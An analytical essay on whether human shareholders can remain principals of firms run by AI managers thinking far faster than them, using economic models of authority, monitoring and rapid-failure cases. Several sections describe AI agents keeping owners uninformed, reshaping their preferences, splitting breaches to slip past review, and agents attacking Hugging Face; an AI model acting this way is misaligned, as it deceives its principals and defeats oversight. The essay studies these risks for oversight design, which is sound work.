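# Human ownership and control in an economy run by faster AI minds

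## The scenario and the basic terms

Since the 1990s, a small number of economists and futurists have written about what would happen to people once machines do almost all the work. A common answer is that people would live on the income from the shares, land and computers they own. That answer becomes harder to interpret if the machines also think far faster than their owners.

In this scenario, a woman owns one per cent of a company that makes batteries. AI systems manage and staff the company, and they also run its lithium suppliers and the firms that buy its batteries. All of these AI systems think 1,000 times faster than she does. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a nearly identical company, which replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its employees with robots and its chief executive with a program. Each step is good for profits. Eventually an algorithm-run venture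 fund replaces the human owners too, whereas here the woman remains a shareholder. The law entitles her to a dividend, to one per cent of the votes at the annual meeting, and to sell her shares when she likes. She has never met the managers and could not follow a day of their deliberations. In what sense does she own the company? And in what sense do the AI systems work for her, rather than for each other or for nobody?

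A *principal* is a party on whose behalf, and under whose authority, another party, the *agent*, acts. A client is her lawyer's principal and, on paper, shareholders are their managers' principals. Someone who waters a neighbour's roses unasked acts on the neighbour's behalf but under nobody's authority, so the neighbour is not a principal. *Capital* is the stock of things people own that help to produce something or bring in an income. The battery company's capital is mostly computers, robots and buildings, and a share is a claim on them. A *rentier* lives on income from property rather than from work. The shareholder is certainly a rentier, but it is less clear that she is a principal, since she could draw the same dividend from managers who would act the same way if she did not exist.

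A *fast mind* is an AI system, or a human brain copied into software, that does more thinking per hour than a human. Its *speed factor*, s, is the number of years of thinking it does per calendar year, so a human has s = 1. The speed factor does not measure how good the thinking is. *Calendar time* is ordinary clock time, and *machine time* is calendar time multiplied by s. At s = 1,000, the conversion is as follows.

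| Calendar time | Machine time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 6 weeks |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 month | about 83 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

If the shareholder sleeps for eight hours before answering a question from the managers, they wait eleven months in machine time. Annual meetings are 1,000 machine years apart, so the previous meeting is as distant for the managers as the year 1026 is for a company board in 2026.

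### Hanson's emulation scenario

The figure of 1,000 comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who gave the first detailed treatment of such an economy. He sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) and worked it out at book length in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). His fast minds are emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of the cells in a human brain, built from a detailed scan, that responds to inputs as the original brain would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone has written human-level AI from scratch, and then applies textbook economics to that scenario.

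Most of the results follow from copying. A firm can train one em for a job and copy it as many times as its hardware allows, so the supply of labour grows as fast as factories can build computers. Competition drives wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and humans cannot compete for jobs at those wages. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans must retire, though collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), quotes the book's description of people "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Ems run at a wide range of speeds, typically 1,000 times human speed, and the economy doubles every few weeks or every month, compared with about every 15 years now. The whole era may last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience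 as one or two thousand years.

Caplan thought it silly to call these retirees marginal. In a further exchange on Econlib, he asked whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they do not assemble the cars themselves. Hanson agreed that humans could for a while own most of the em world and direct how its spare resources are spent. The comparison fits the battery company up to a point, but the shareholders of General Motors live at the same speed as its workers. Managers would take years to ruin the firm, which gives the shareholders time to respond.

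Parts of the scenario apply to AI systems as well as to copied brains. On his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, Jim Rutt argued that AI software would probably come first and leave little reason to develop emulation. Hanson answered that at past rates of progress, human-level software was two to four centuries off. Events since then have fit Rutt's view much better. AI software can also be copied and run at different speeds, with a labour supply limited only by hardware, since none of this requires that the mind was once a person's. Human motives carry over less easily, and Hanson's hope that ems would let their retired human forebears keep their property depends partly on those motives.

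### Four things called "fast"

Discussions of fast machines tend to run together four quantities that can vary separately.

The variable s measures *serial thinking speed*, which is how quickly one mind gets through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. The *number of parallel copies* is how many minds work at once. Hanson estimates that the hardware cost of an em is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of perhaps a million-fold in either direction. One em at s = 1,000 therefore costs about the same as a thousand ems at human speed, and either option gives the buyer a thousand years of thought per calendar year. A thousand human-speed copies can check a thousand supply contracts by this evening, but they can't finish a negotiation that would take two humans a year, because each offer has to answer the last one. Two ems at s = 1,000 could finish that negotiation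 by this evening. A human shareholder would receive more reports than she could read if there were many copies, and if the minds were also fast, each report would be out of date by the time she read it.

*Reaction time* is the delay between an event and the response to it. A higher s shortens the delay, but distance and machinery limit how short it can get. If a human reacts in about a tenth of a second, at s = 1,000 that becomes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two fast minds must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable lag. Hanson gives the same distance for ems who meet in virtual reality. Machinery adds its own delays, and a fast mind running a battery plant must still wait for the chemical reactions. Some fast reactions require no thought, as when a simple trading program responds in well under a millisecond.

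The *growth rate of the economy* is usually given as the time total output takes to double. Hanson holds that the speed of ems by itself "should not much increase growth", and calls it a myth that minds a thousand times faster would make the economy grow a thousand times faster. His 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives three other reasons to expect growth to accelerate. Factories can turn out machine workers much sooner than parents and schools can turn out human ones. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so once most workers are computers, the cost of making workers falls at that rate too. And a growing economy puts more resources into improving computers, so they improve faster.

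Hanson uses history to estimate the size of the jump. Farming and then industry each raised the growth rate between 60- and 250-fold, and he asks what another such jump would do. The essay puts the new doubling time at a week to a month, but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by his multipliers gives three weeks to three months. The book adds a second estimate, based on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass.

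Caplan criticized this number more strongly than any other. He first objected that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, hold back such growth. Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming and before industry, and the obstacles were overcome both times. Caplan answered that doubling world output every month means clearing an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and he put the chance of that at one in a million at most, even if ems arrive. Hanson's reply fairly answers the claim that such jumps are impossible, but it gives much weaker support for any particular doubling time because it rests on two cases. The growth figure is probably the least well-supported number in the scenario, but much of the scenario doesn't depend on it. A world of very fast minds whose economy doubles only every ten years is still coherent.

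The growth rate also differs between the two clocks. If output doubles every calendar month, the shareholder sees the economy grow about 4,000-fold in a year. For her managers at s = 1,000, each doubling takes 83 machine years, or roughly a lifetime's career, as Hanson remarked to Rutt. They see the economy grow by less than one per cent per machine year, more slowly than the world economy grows now.

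Different problems of human ownership depend on different items on this list. Supervision depends on reaction time when harm comes quickly, on serial speed when plans mature between inspections, and on the number of copies when there is too much to inspect. Serial speed also determines how much management happens between shareholder meetings, how many machine years of politics human property has to survive per calendar year, and how much room there is for dispute over whose clock to use in counting consumption. The human share of wealth depends on the growth rate and the accompanying interest rate. Whether someone is a principal depends mostly on authority and only loosely on speed. How much an agent can gain at a principal's expense depends on how much the principal cannot observe, which increases with both speed and the number of copies.

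### Why human income would come from property

The shareholder in the example has no job. Hanson estimated in his essay that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an economy in which people live on dividends would be very different from today's. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes conditions under which the share of income that goes to wages falls to zero.

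In Restrepo's model, either people or computers can do each kind of work. The amount done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. The model's two premises are that α eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit. The first is what Restrepo means by artificial general intelligence, and it covers physical work by machines as well as therapy and nursing. He also assumes constant returns to scale and competitive markets, in which compute and labour each earn what they add to output.

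Some work is what Restrepo calls a bottleneck: output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too. Energy, logistics and decision making are among his examples. The supply of human labour is fixed in the model, so if any bottleneck stayed in human hands alone it would eventually hold back everything else. The economy therefore ends up using compute for all of them. From then on people and computers no longer multiply each other's productivity. They simply add up. In the case where all work is bottleneck work, output is

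Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is now total compute, A is the output from one unit of compute, and H is all human skill, expressed as the compute it would take to replicate it. A worker earns the value of the compute she saves. That is more than nothing, and it stays put while Q grows. Labour's share of GDP is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero. If people keep some inessential work to themselves, the share is lower still, because those jobs must pay less than it would cost to automate them.

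Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Ten billion people at the lower figure make H about 10^26. On those numbers, labour's share would fall to half when compute reaches 10^26 and to one per cent at 10^28, ten million times today's stock. The theorem describes a limit but not how many years it would take to approach it.

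The result also concerns labor's share of income rather than poverty. Total wages are at least as high as before, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If people must also compete with machines for land or energy, the argument weakens, though Restrepo expects AI to enlarge the supply of both. Almost all income goes to the owners of compute, but the model doesn't specify who they are. Restrepo mentions the possibility of a universal income, or of treating compute as a public resource. Someone with no property and no income from such a scheme might still earn a decent wage by today's standards, but it would be a vanishingly small fraction of total output.

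This argument does not use the speed factor, s. Q counts operations across the whole economy, so one mind at s = 1,000 adds as much to Q as a thousand minds at s = 1. People would therefore come to depend on property even if AI systems thought no faster than humans.

Hanson's book appears to conflict with Restrepo because the two classify income from machine work differently. In Hanson's book, the share of world income that goes to wages rises because he counts ems as workers and their pay as wages, while Restrepo counts all machine work as income from compute. Much of an em's pay goes to the owner of the hardware it rents anyway.

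### How far AI agents work alone in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the models are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays other press coverage, says the most capable models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished 46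 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Researchers still set the direction, and they often find mistakes in work that looks finished. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage on real work, and that the gap is widening.

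These are measures of how long an agent can go without direction, not speed factors. The battery company is an extrapolation several steps beyond them. It assumes that unsupervised work spreads to every job, including the judgment-heavy ones where progress is slowest, and it takes its speed from a book about a technology that nobody has built. Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had printed his opening too boldly. His draft said that people "might" be amazed by the coming economy, but the printed version used "would". The number 1,000 is best read as a stand-in for "much faster". Even at s = 10, ten machine years pass between the shareholder's two annual meetings, which is longer than many chief executives keep the job.

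## What makes someone a principal

Lawyers, economists and people who write about AI agents mean different things by "principal", so whether the battery company's shareholder is one depends on who is using the word.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) sets out the standard US legal definition, which comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of court-made law. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows another, the agent, that she wants him to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and he agrees. He then owes her a duty of loyalty, meaning that he must act in her interests rather than his own. She must also have a continuing right to control him, which she exercises mainly by giving instructions.

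Economists use the word more loosely. For them, a principal is anyone who sets the terms of someone else's work and bears the result. They assume that the agent has his own aims, and they study what the principal loses as a result. A standard example treats shareholders as principals and company directors as their agents. Yet Kolt notes that, under the Restatement, this relationship is not "true agency". Shareholders can vote directors out, but they generally can't give them orders. The woman who owns one per cent of the battery company is therefore a principal to an economist but not to a lawyer. The same would be true if humans ran the company.

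*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI agents in markets, offers a third definition, under which a principal is "any stakeholder that deploys AI agents". This covers both a consumer who sends an assistant to find a flat and a platform that sets up a system to answer the consumer's questions. The shareholder has deployed no agents, so she fails this test too. Her battery company's AI managers have deployed the systems that work under them, so if an AI manager can be a stakeholder, most of the company's principals are software.

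All three definitions are hard to apply to a shopping assistant. Its developer can configure it, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out. Suppose a man uses this assistant to buy a kettle and pays ten pounds too much. The deployment test yields two principals with opposed interests, because the developer deployed the assistant to the public and the man deployed it on his errand. The economic test divides the role between them, since the developer set the terms and the man bears the result. The legal definition yields no principal, because software cannot consent to be anyone's agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents, though she would adapt that law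 rather than abandon it. *AI Agents are not ready* also counts the companies that train and host the model among the parties that shape what it does.

### Why an AI system is not an agent in law

According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent; programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that "at present" leaves room for change and that the commentary cites only one article in support. Some scholars disagree, including Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already allows for intelligent agents who use discretion and sometimes go against instructions. Others, such as Shawn Bayern, think agency law would only complicate matters when an algorithm does something unexpected.

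Kolt raises the possibility that the case for applying agency law grows with a system's autonomy. But he also quotes Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so treating a system that is out of control as an agent could free its owner from liability.

So far, courts have held the company behind the software responsible. The advocacy group Better Markets describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The group also quotes Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, as saying that an agentic AI system lacks the capacity to be an agent.

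This rule helps people whom software has harmed, but it does little for the shareholder. Calling the managers her company's instruments doesn't let her direct them, and an instrument owes nobody loyalty. Engineering could provide control instead. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design, in particular the division of work between a user's program and the servers it calls on, can restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human one. These restraints don't depend on the agent's consent, but somebody still has to choose them.

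### Formal and real authority

The right to make a decision and actual control over it often belong to different people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right *formal authority* and the control *real authority*, and they model how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

A principal hires an agent to find a project. There are at least three candidates, which look alike at first but differ in how much profit they would bring the principal and how much private benefit, such as easier work or a better career, they would bring the agent. At least one would be a disaster for the principal, and at least one would be a disaster for the agent, so if either of them can't tell the candidates apart, they do better to choose none than to pick at random.

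Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. The agent makes a recommendation and the principal decides, with the following results.

- If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. She overrules the agent if he recommended a different one.
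- If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. On average it is worth αB to her, where α is above zero and at most one, and measures how well his choice suits her. She cannot identify a better project and expects to gain from this one, so she approves it. She has formal authority and he has real authority.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Her expected payoff is therefore

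u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what investigating costs her. Take B = 100, e = 0.9 and α = 0.7. If she is informed half the time, she can expect 81.5 before costs, and the agent effectively makes the decision 45 per cent of the time. If she is informed one time in a hundred, she can expect about 63, and he makes it 89 per cent of the time.

The principal investigates until (1 − αe)B equals the marginal cost of investigating. Because (1 − αe) is smaller when the agent is diligent and their interests are close, she then has less reason to check. The agent works harder when she interferes less, because his findings are more likely to determine the decision.

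If she has m agents, her burden depends on the total attention she gives them, mE, so every agent she adds makes it harder to look into any of them. E falls, and she approves more projects that she would have rejected had she known more. Aghion and Tirole find that the most profitable firm in the model always has an overloaded principal. Because she is overloaded, the agents believe she will interfere less, so they take more initiative. A promise to leave them alone would not have the same effect, because they would not believe she would keep it.

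Other circumstances have the same effect. An owner with one per cent of the profits gets only one per cent of the gain from investigating, so she will usually leave it to the other owners. If a decision is urgent, time spent checking it reduces profit, so she checks briefly or not at all. If the agent can act without prior approval, the owner will reverse his decision only when the loss outweighs the difficulty of stepping in, which can be as great as that of impeaching a president.

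If AI managers think 1,000 times faster than their owner, e could be close to one and E close to zero. Her payoff is then roughly αB, which depends almost entirely on how well the managers' choices suit her. Her right to overrule them adds almost nothing. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but note that principals can affect it through recruitment, training and rules. An owner who cannot follow her managers' decisions would have to exercise most of her control in these ways, before the decisions are made.

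In the model, such managers also have a reason to keep her uninformed. An agent can make her investigation easier by sharing what he knows, but he gains from this only if β, the fraction of his best possible benefit that he would get from her favourite project, exceeds e. An agent who nearly always knows the answer has an e close to one, so he does better to keep quiet unless their interests almost coincide. This assumes that he has a private benefit to protect, which may or may not be true of an AI system.

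### Four conditions, and some hard cases

The model's principal prefers some projects to others, sometimes knows enough to choose between them, and can enforce her refusal. In law, she also gives instructions. Together, these features suggest that a principal in the full sense has ends of her own, can convey them to the agent, can judge the result, and can dismiss the agent. People meet each condition to varying degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agents similarly, describing each by a profile of capacities such as planning and learning rather than classifying it as an agent or not.

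The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between an agent that misunderstands its principal's instructions and a principal who cannot say what she wants. Better AI models reduce the first problem but may not reduce the second. In a study they describe, people who did paid online tasks wrote down which tasks they liked. One preferred games and puzzles, and refused anything that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or involved recording audio. A language model could use this description to rank new tasks, and reasonably infer that the person would also dislike recording video. People would find it much harder to describe what they want from a house, let alone from an economy. Shahidi and colleagues expect that AI agents could help by noticing, for example, that a buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows near parks.

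A five-year-old queen has formal authority over her whole kingdom, but a regent governs in her name. She has many goals, though few of them concern government policy, and she can neither judge the regent's work nor dismiss him. But she will grow up, and a regent who expects to answer to her in thirteen years has a reason to be careful now. Human owners would not grow up to match their AI managers, and the difference in ability might well increase.

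An adult under guardianship often does better on the first two conditions. A man with dementia may know that he wants to stay in his own house, and say so. His guardian owes him loyalty, but a court appoints her and only a court can remove her. His legal protection therefore depends on how well the court understands what she is doing. If people held their wealth on similar terms, their protection would depend largely on who acted as the court and whether it could keep up with the managers.

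A principal need not pay constant attention. An investor might leave her broker written instructions to hold 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, avoid tobacco companies and rebalance every quarter, then sail round the world for a year. She is clearly still a principal while she is away, because the instructions are hers, she can compare the account with them when she returns, and she can move her money. The arrangement is weakest when something happens that the instructions don't cover. A human broker might meet a few such cases in a year. Managers at s = 1,000 have a thousand machine years in the same year to meet them, and could end up making most of their decisions without instructions.

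A voter can help to dismiss a government, but only with millions of others. She conveys her wishes with a mark on a ballot every few years, and she has as little reason to study the government's results as the owner of one per cent of a firm has to study the firm's. It is more accurate to call the electorate the principal and the voter a small part of it. The battery shareholder is in a similar position, except that she can also sell her shares. Selling is less of a threat if similar AI systems manage every other company she could invest in.

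### Principals and beneficiaries

A *beneficiary* is someone whose interests another party serves. A beneficiary may also be a principal, but a mere beneficiary does not direct the party that serves her. Someone whose neighbour waters her roses unasked is a mere beneficiary, and so, for most purposes, is a young queen under a good regent.

For two thousand years, legal systems have given legal personality to things that aren't people, including Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic endowments known as waqfs, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Human officeholders act for them, and courts can question, prosecute and replace those officeholders. In India an idol can own land even though it meets none of the four conditions, so legal ownership is no evidence that the owner is a principal. The abstract describes AI agents as the reverse case,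 since they act in the world without any legal status. An economy of human owners and AI managers could combine the two. The owners would have a legal status they couldn't use, and courts couldn't prosecute the AI managers who acted for them.

Someone is a principal, rather than a mere beneficiary, to the extent that the managers would act differently if she wanted something else. Suppose all the human shareholders decided that the company should stop mining lithium in a certain valley, even though this would reduce their dividends. If the managers would stop, the shareholders are principals to that extent. If the managers would carry on because they had concluded that higher dividends were better for the shareholders, the shareholders are beneficiaries. They might be better off as beneficiaries, since principals can give foolish instructions, but they would have no way to correct the managers'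 mistakes about what was good for them.

### When the agent shapes the principal's ends

This test assumes that the shareholders' wishes are their own. Economists usually make the same assumption, taking preferences as given and fairly stable. Minds far more capable than ours could make it false by shaping what shareholders want, much as parents shape what a young child wants.

A five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can change many of them. They sometimes use pressure or tricks, but more often they point out consequences, work out where her wishes would lead, or show her something new. She is likely to share their religion and to like their country. Most of what she knows about the world comes from them, and she knows too little to notice when someone is exploiting her, which is partly why the law restricts what adults may do to children. If the gap in understanding of the world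 and human psychology between AI systems and adults were as wide as the gap between parents and a young child, adshared preferences among adults could become similarly easy to change. People might then need legal protections now reserved for children, and economists could no longer safely assume that each person is the best judge of her own interests.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with this ability could raise α without changing his own plans, by changing which project the principal likes best. She would convey her wishes clearly, judge the results correctly and see no reason to dismiss him. Three of the conditions would hold but no longer protect her, because they all depend on the first. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one way to exercise power over people is to align their preferences and beliefs with one's own interests.

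A good reply is that adults already form their preferences under the influence of advertisers, doctors, teachers and financial advisers, and people still regard them as principals. A patient who wants an operation only because her surgeon explained it is still the one who consents to it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an AI agent that helps people discover what they want to a good coach or therapist. Liberal societies also restrict some attempts to exploit people's desires, such as the marketing of addictive products, without generally treating adults as children.

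The reply shows that outside influence doesn't by itself stop someone from being a principal. It is less convincing about a single adviser who is much more capable than the shareholder and also manages her property. Advertisers compete, and a patient can ask a second surgeon who thinks about as fast as the first. Where an adviser profits from the advice, the law often imposes special duties on him, and other humans can understand enough of what he did to enforce them. Each of these safeguards weakens as the gap in ability grows. Speed matters too, because a ten-second pause by the shareholder in conversation gives a manager at s = 1,000 nearly three hours to plan its next remark.

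None of this shows that AI systems would want to reshape anyone's preferences, or that adults are as malleable as five-year-olds. The useful question is whether the shareholder would keep her new preference if she learned how she acquired it, and whether anyone independent of her managers could tell her.

### What is lost when a condition fails

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes three possible meanings of human "disempowerment". He begins with *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. This can be harmless, as when an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*. He stays mostly neutral on what makes it illegitimate, though he suggests it matters whether the holder could use the power against people's interests. On one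 view he discusses, domination exists even if nobody ever uses the power. Owners who cannot dismiss their managers would then already be dominated, however well the managers treat them.

*Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. A shareholder could fail all four conditions for being a principal and still avoid incapacitation entirely, as long as the dividends kept coming and the managers meant well.

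*Disenfranchisement* is humanity as a whole losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It would happen if people could no longer convey their wishes or judge results beyond their private affairs. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The humans might flourish and run their own planet, yet have no say in nearly everything that happened in the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

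Caplan's contented retirees, then, need not be incapacitated, but they could still be dominated and disenfranchised. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is speculative. It is strongest if AI systems have goals of enormous scope and pursue them without limit, and nobody has shown that they will. But he is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he sets aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape. The battery company's managers don't have to seize power. The shareholder loses real authority because she cannot keep up with the decisions, and she keeps approving them because she has no better proposal.

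## Supervising an agent that acts faster than its principal

The battery company's shareholder might fail to keep up with her managers because they are cleverer, or only because they are faster. To isolate speed, suppose the company has a single manager, a software copy of her mind that runs at s = 1,000. The copy has her education, judgment and blind spots. She could follow any of its decisions if she had as long to think about it as the copy did.

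Suppose the copy would make about 86 decisions per calendar day at human speed. She can review 100 a day, so she could check them all. At s = 1,000 it makes 86,400 a day, or one a second. The copy still has nearly 17 machine minutes for each decision, but her 100 reviews now cover only 0.12 per cent of them. A bad decision can also do more harm at this speed, because more can happen before she reacts.

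### The share of decisions she can review

If she picks her 100 decisions at random, each one has a probability p = 100/86,400 of review. Assume she recognises a breach of her instructions whenever she sees one. If a breach gains the manager G and getting caught costs it F, it expects to lose pF, so the threat deters it only if

F > G/p = 864G.

A breach worth $100 to the manager therefore requires a penalty of more than $86,400, whereas any penalty over $100 would have been enough when she could check everything.

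A human manager might have a house, a salary and a reputation to lose, but it is less clear what an AI manager could forfeit on that scale. Losing the job would deter it only if it valued the job at 864 times the gain from a breach. Shutting it down is a penalty only if it minds, and replacing it with an identical copy changes nothing. It could post a bond if the law let it own property. Otherwise the company that supplied it could post the bond, which would give the supplier a reason to train it well but would not give the manager a reason to behave.

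Random review is much better at catching repeated breaches than single ones. A manager that commits a breach every minute has about a 19 per cent chance of getting through one day undetected, and almost no chance of getting through a week, while a single large breach escapes review 99.88 per cent of the time. She can also learn about the manager from reviews, even if no penalty would change its behaviour. If AI managers are copies of each other, one breach is evidence about all of them, and she can have them all retrained. But a short clean record is weak evidence. After a day in which all 100 reviews are clean, she can be 95 per cent confident only that there are fewer than about 2,600 breaches a day. After a clean month, that figure falls to about 86.

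She could instead read the 100 decisions that involve the most money. A dishonest manager would then split a large breach into many small ones, much as people split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. She would do best to read some of the largest decisions and a random sample of the rest.

One software company has already met a milder version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by using AI, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. There were also more developers at work, so total volume was 3.1 times as high. The company had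 only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

Human review did not keep pace with the changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers looked at rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, so reviewers kept their formal authority while their real authority shrank. If only a review with a comment would catch a breach, the penalty needed to deter one rose from 2.6 to 4.8 times the gain. That is far below 864 times, but the rise took only about a year, and people were still directing the work.

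The company merged 85 per cent of proposed changes, down from 91, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A high merge rate means little once reviewers become lenient, and neither figure measures defects that surface late or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so its gains are probably near the top of what others could expect. Under stricter controls, AI was estimated to multiply each developer's output by about 1.5.

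### The harm done before anyone reacts

The loss from a mistake that continues until someone stops it is

L = r × T,

where r is the loss per minute and T is the number of minutes from the first harmful act to the stop. T includes the time people take to notice a problem, understand it and act. A faster agent can raise r while human T stays the same. Suppose a pricing error costs the battery company $10 an hour when the manager works at human speed, and the shareholder needs a day to stop it. She loses $240. If the manager makes the same error 1,000 times as often, she loses $240,000.

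The full multiplication applies only to businesses that don't have to wait for machinery or chemistry. Share trading rarely has to, and it has two well-documented cases, though the programs involved were simple and did no thinking.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives a timeline from the official report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 share index, and by 2.45 it had sold about 35,000. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the selling it triggered took the index down about 3 per cent in four minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds the exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for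 five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, while the program went on selling until 2.51.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but slides that the SEC (2010) had presented that May also show the rebound starting at the pause. People had written the rule for the pause beforehand, so nobody had to notice the crash and decide to halt trading. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most human deliberation but would give a mind at s = 1,000 about 83 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, which was possible only because trades can be undone.

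At the brokerage Knight Capital, no such rule stopped the losses. On 1 August 2012 the firm was using new trading software that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth server still ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

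Knight's staff could have caught the error before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, they had to find the fault while the losses grew. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code on those servers started sending unwanted orders too. A long T therefore let the loss continue and also gave people under time pressure a chance to raise r.

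The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the program within about a second. A slow principal can make T very short by choosing in advance what should trigger a stop, but she has to know which quantity to watch and accept false alarms. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

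It can take much longer to discover what AI agents have done. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. At s = 1,000, nine days would be about 25 machine years.

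Automatic stops may be less dependable against agents that differ from people in more than speed. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls them "partly an illusion" in a scenario where people cannot translate an AI agent's reasoning into concepts they possess. He offers this as an extreme case to prepare for rather than a forecast. The shareholder can understand the reasoning of a copy of her own mind, so a well-chosen stop would still work for her.

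### When faster action makes cooperation harder

Checking a faster agent's results more often can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed this in a model of partners who cannot see each other's effort, only results that depend partly on luck. If they could observe effort perfectly, three changes would have the same effect on cooperation: a lower interest rate, a shorter time before partners can change what they are doing, and a shorter delay before they see results. With noisy results, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but when the rate is already low, quicker action and quicker reports both make it harder.

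Suppose two partners run a shop. Cooperation is worth 2g a day to each, and either could gain an extra g a day by shirking. Sales come at random, averaging one a day when both work and half that when one shirks. The partners' only threat is to stop cooperating for a while after a day without sales, which would cost each of them K.

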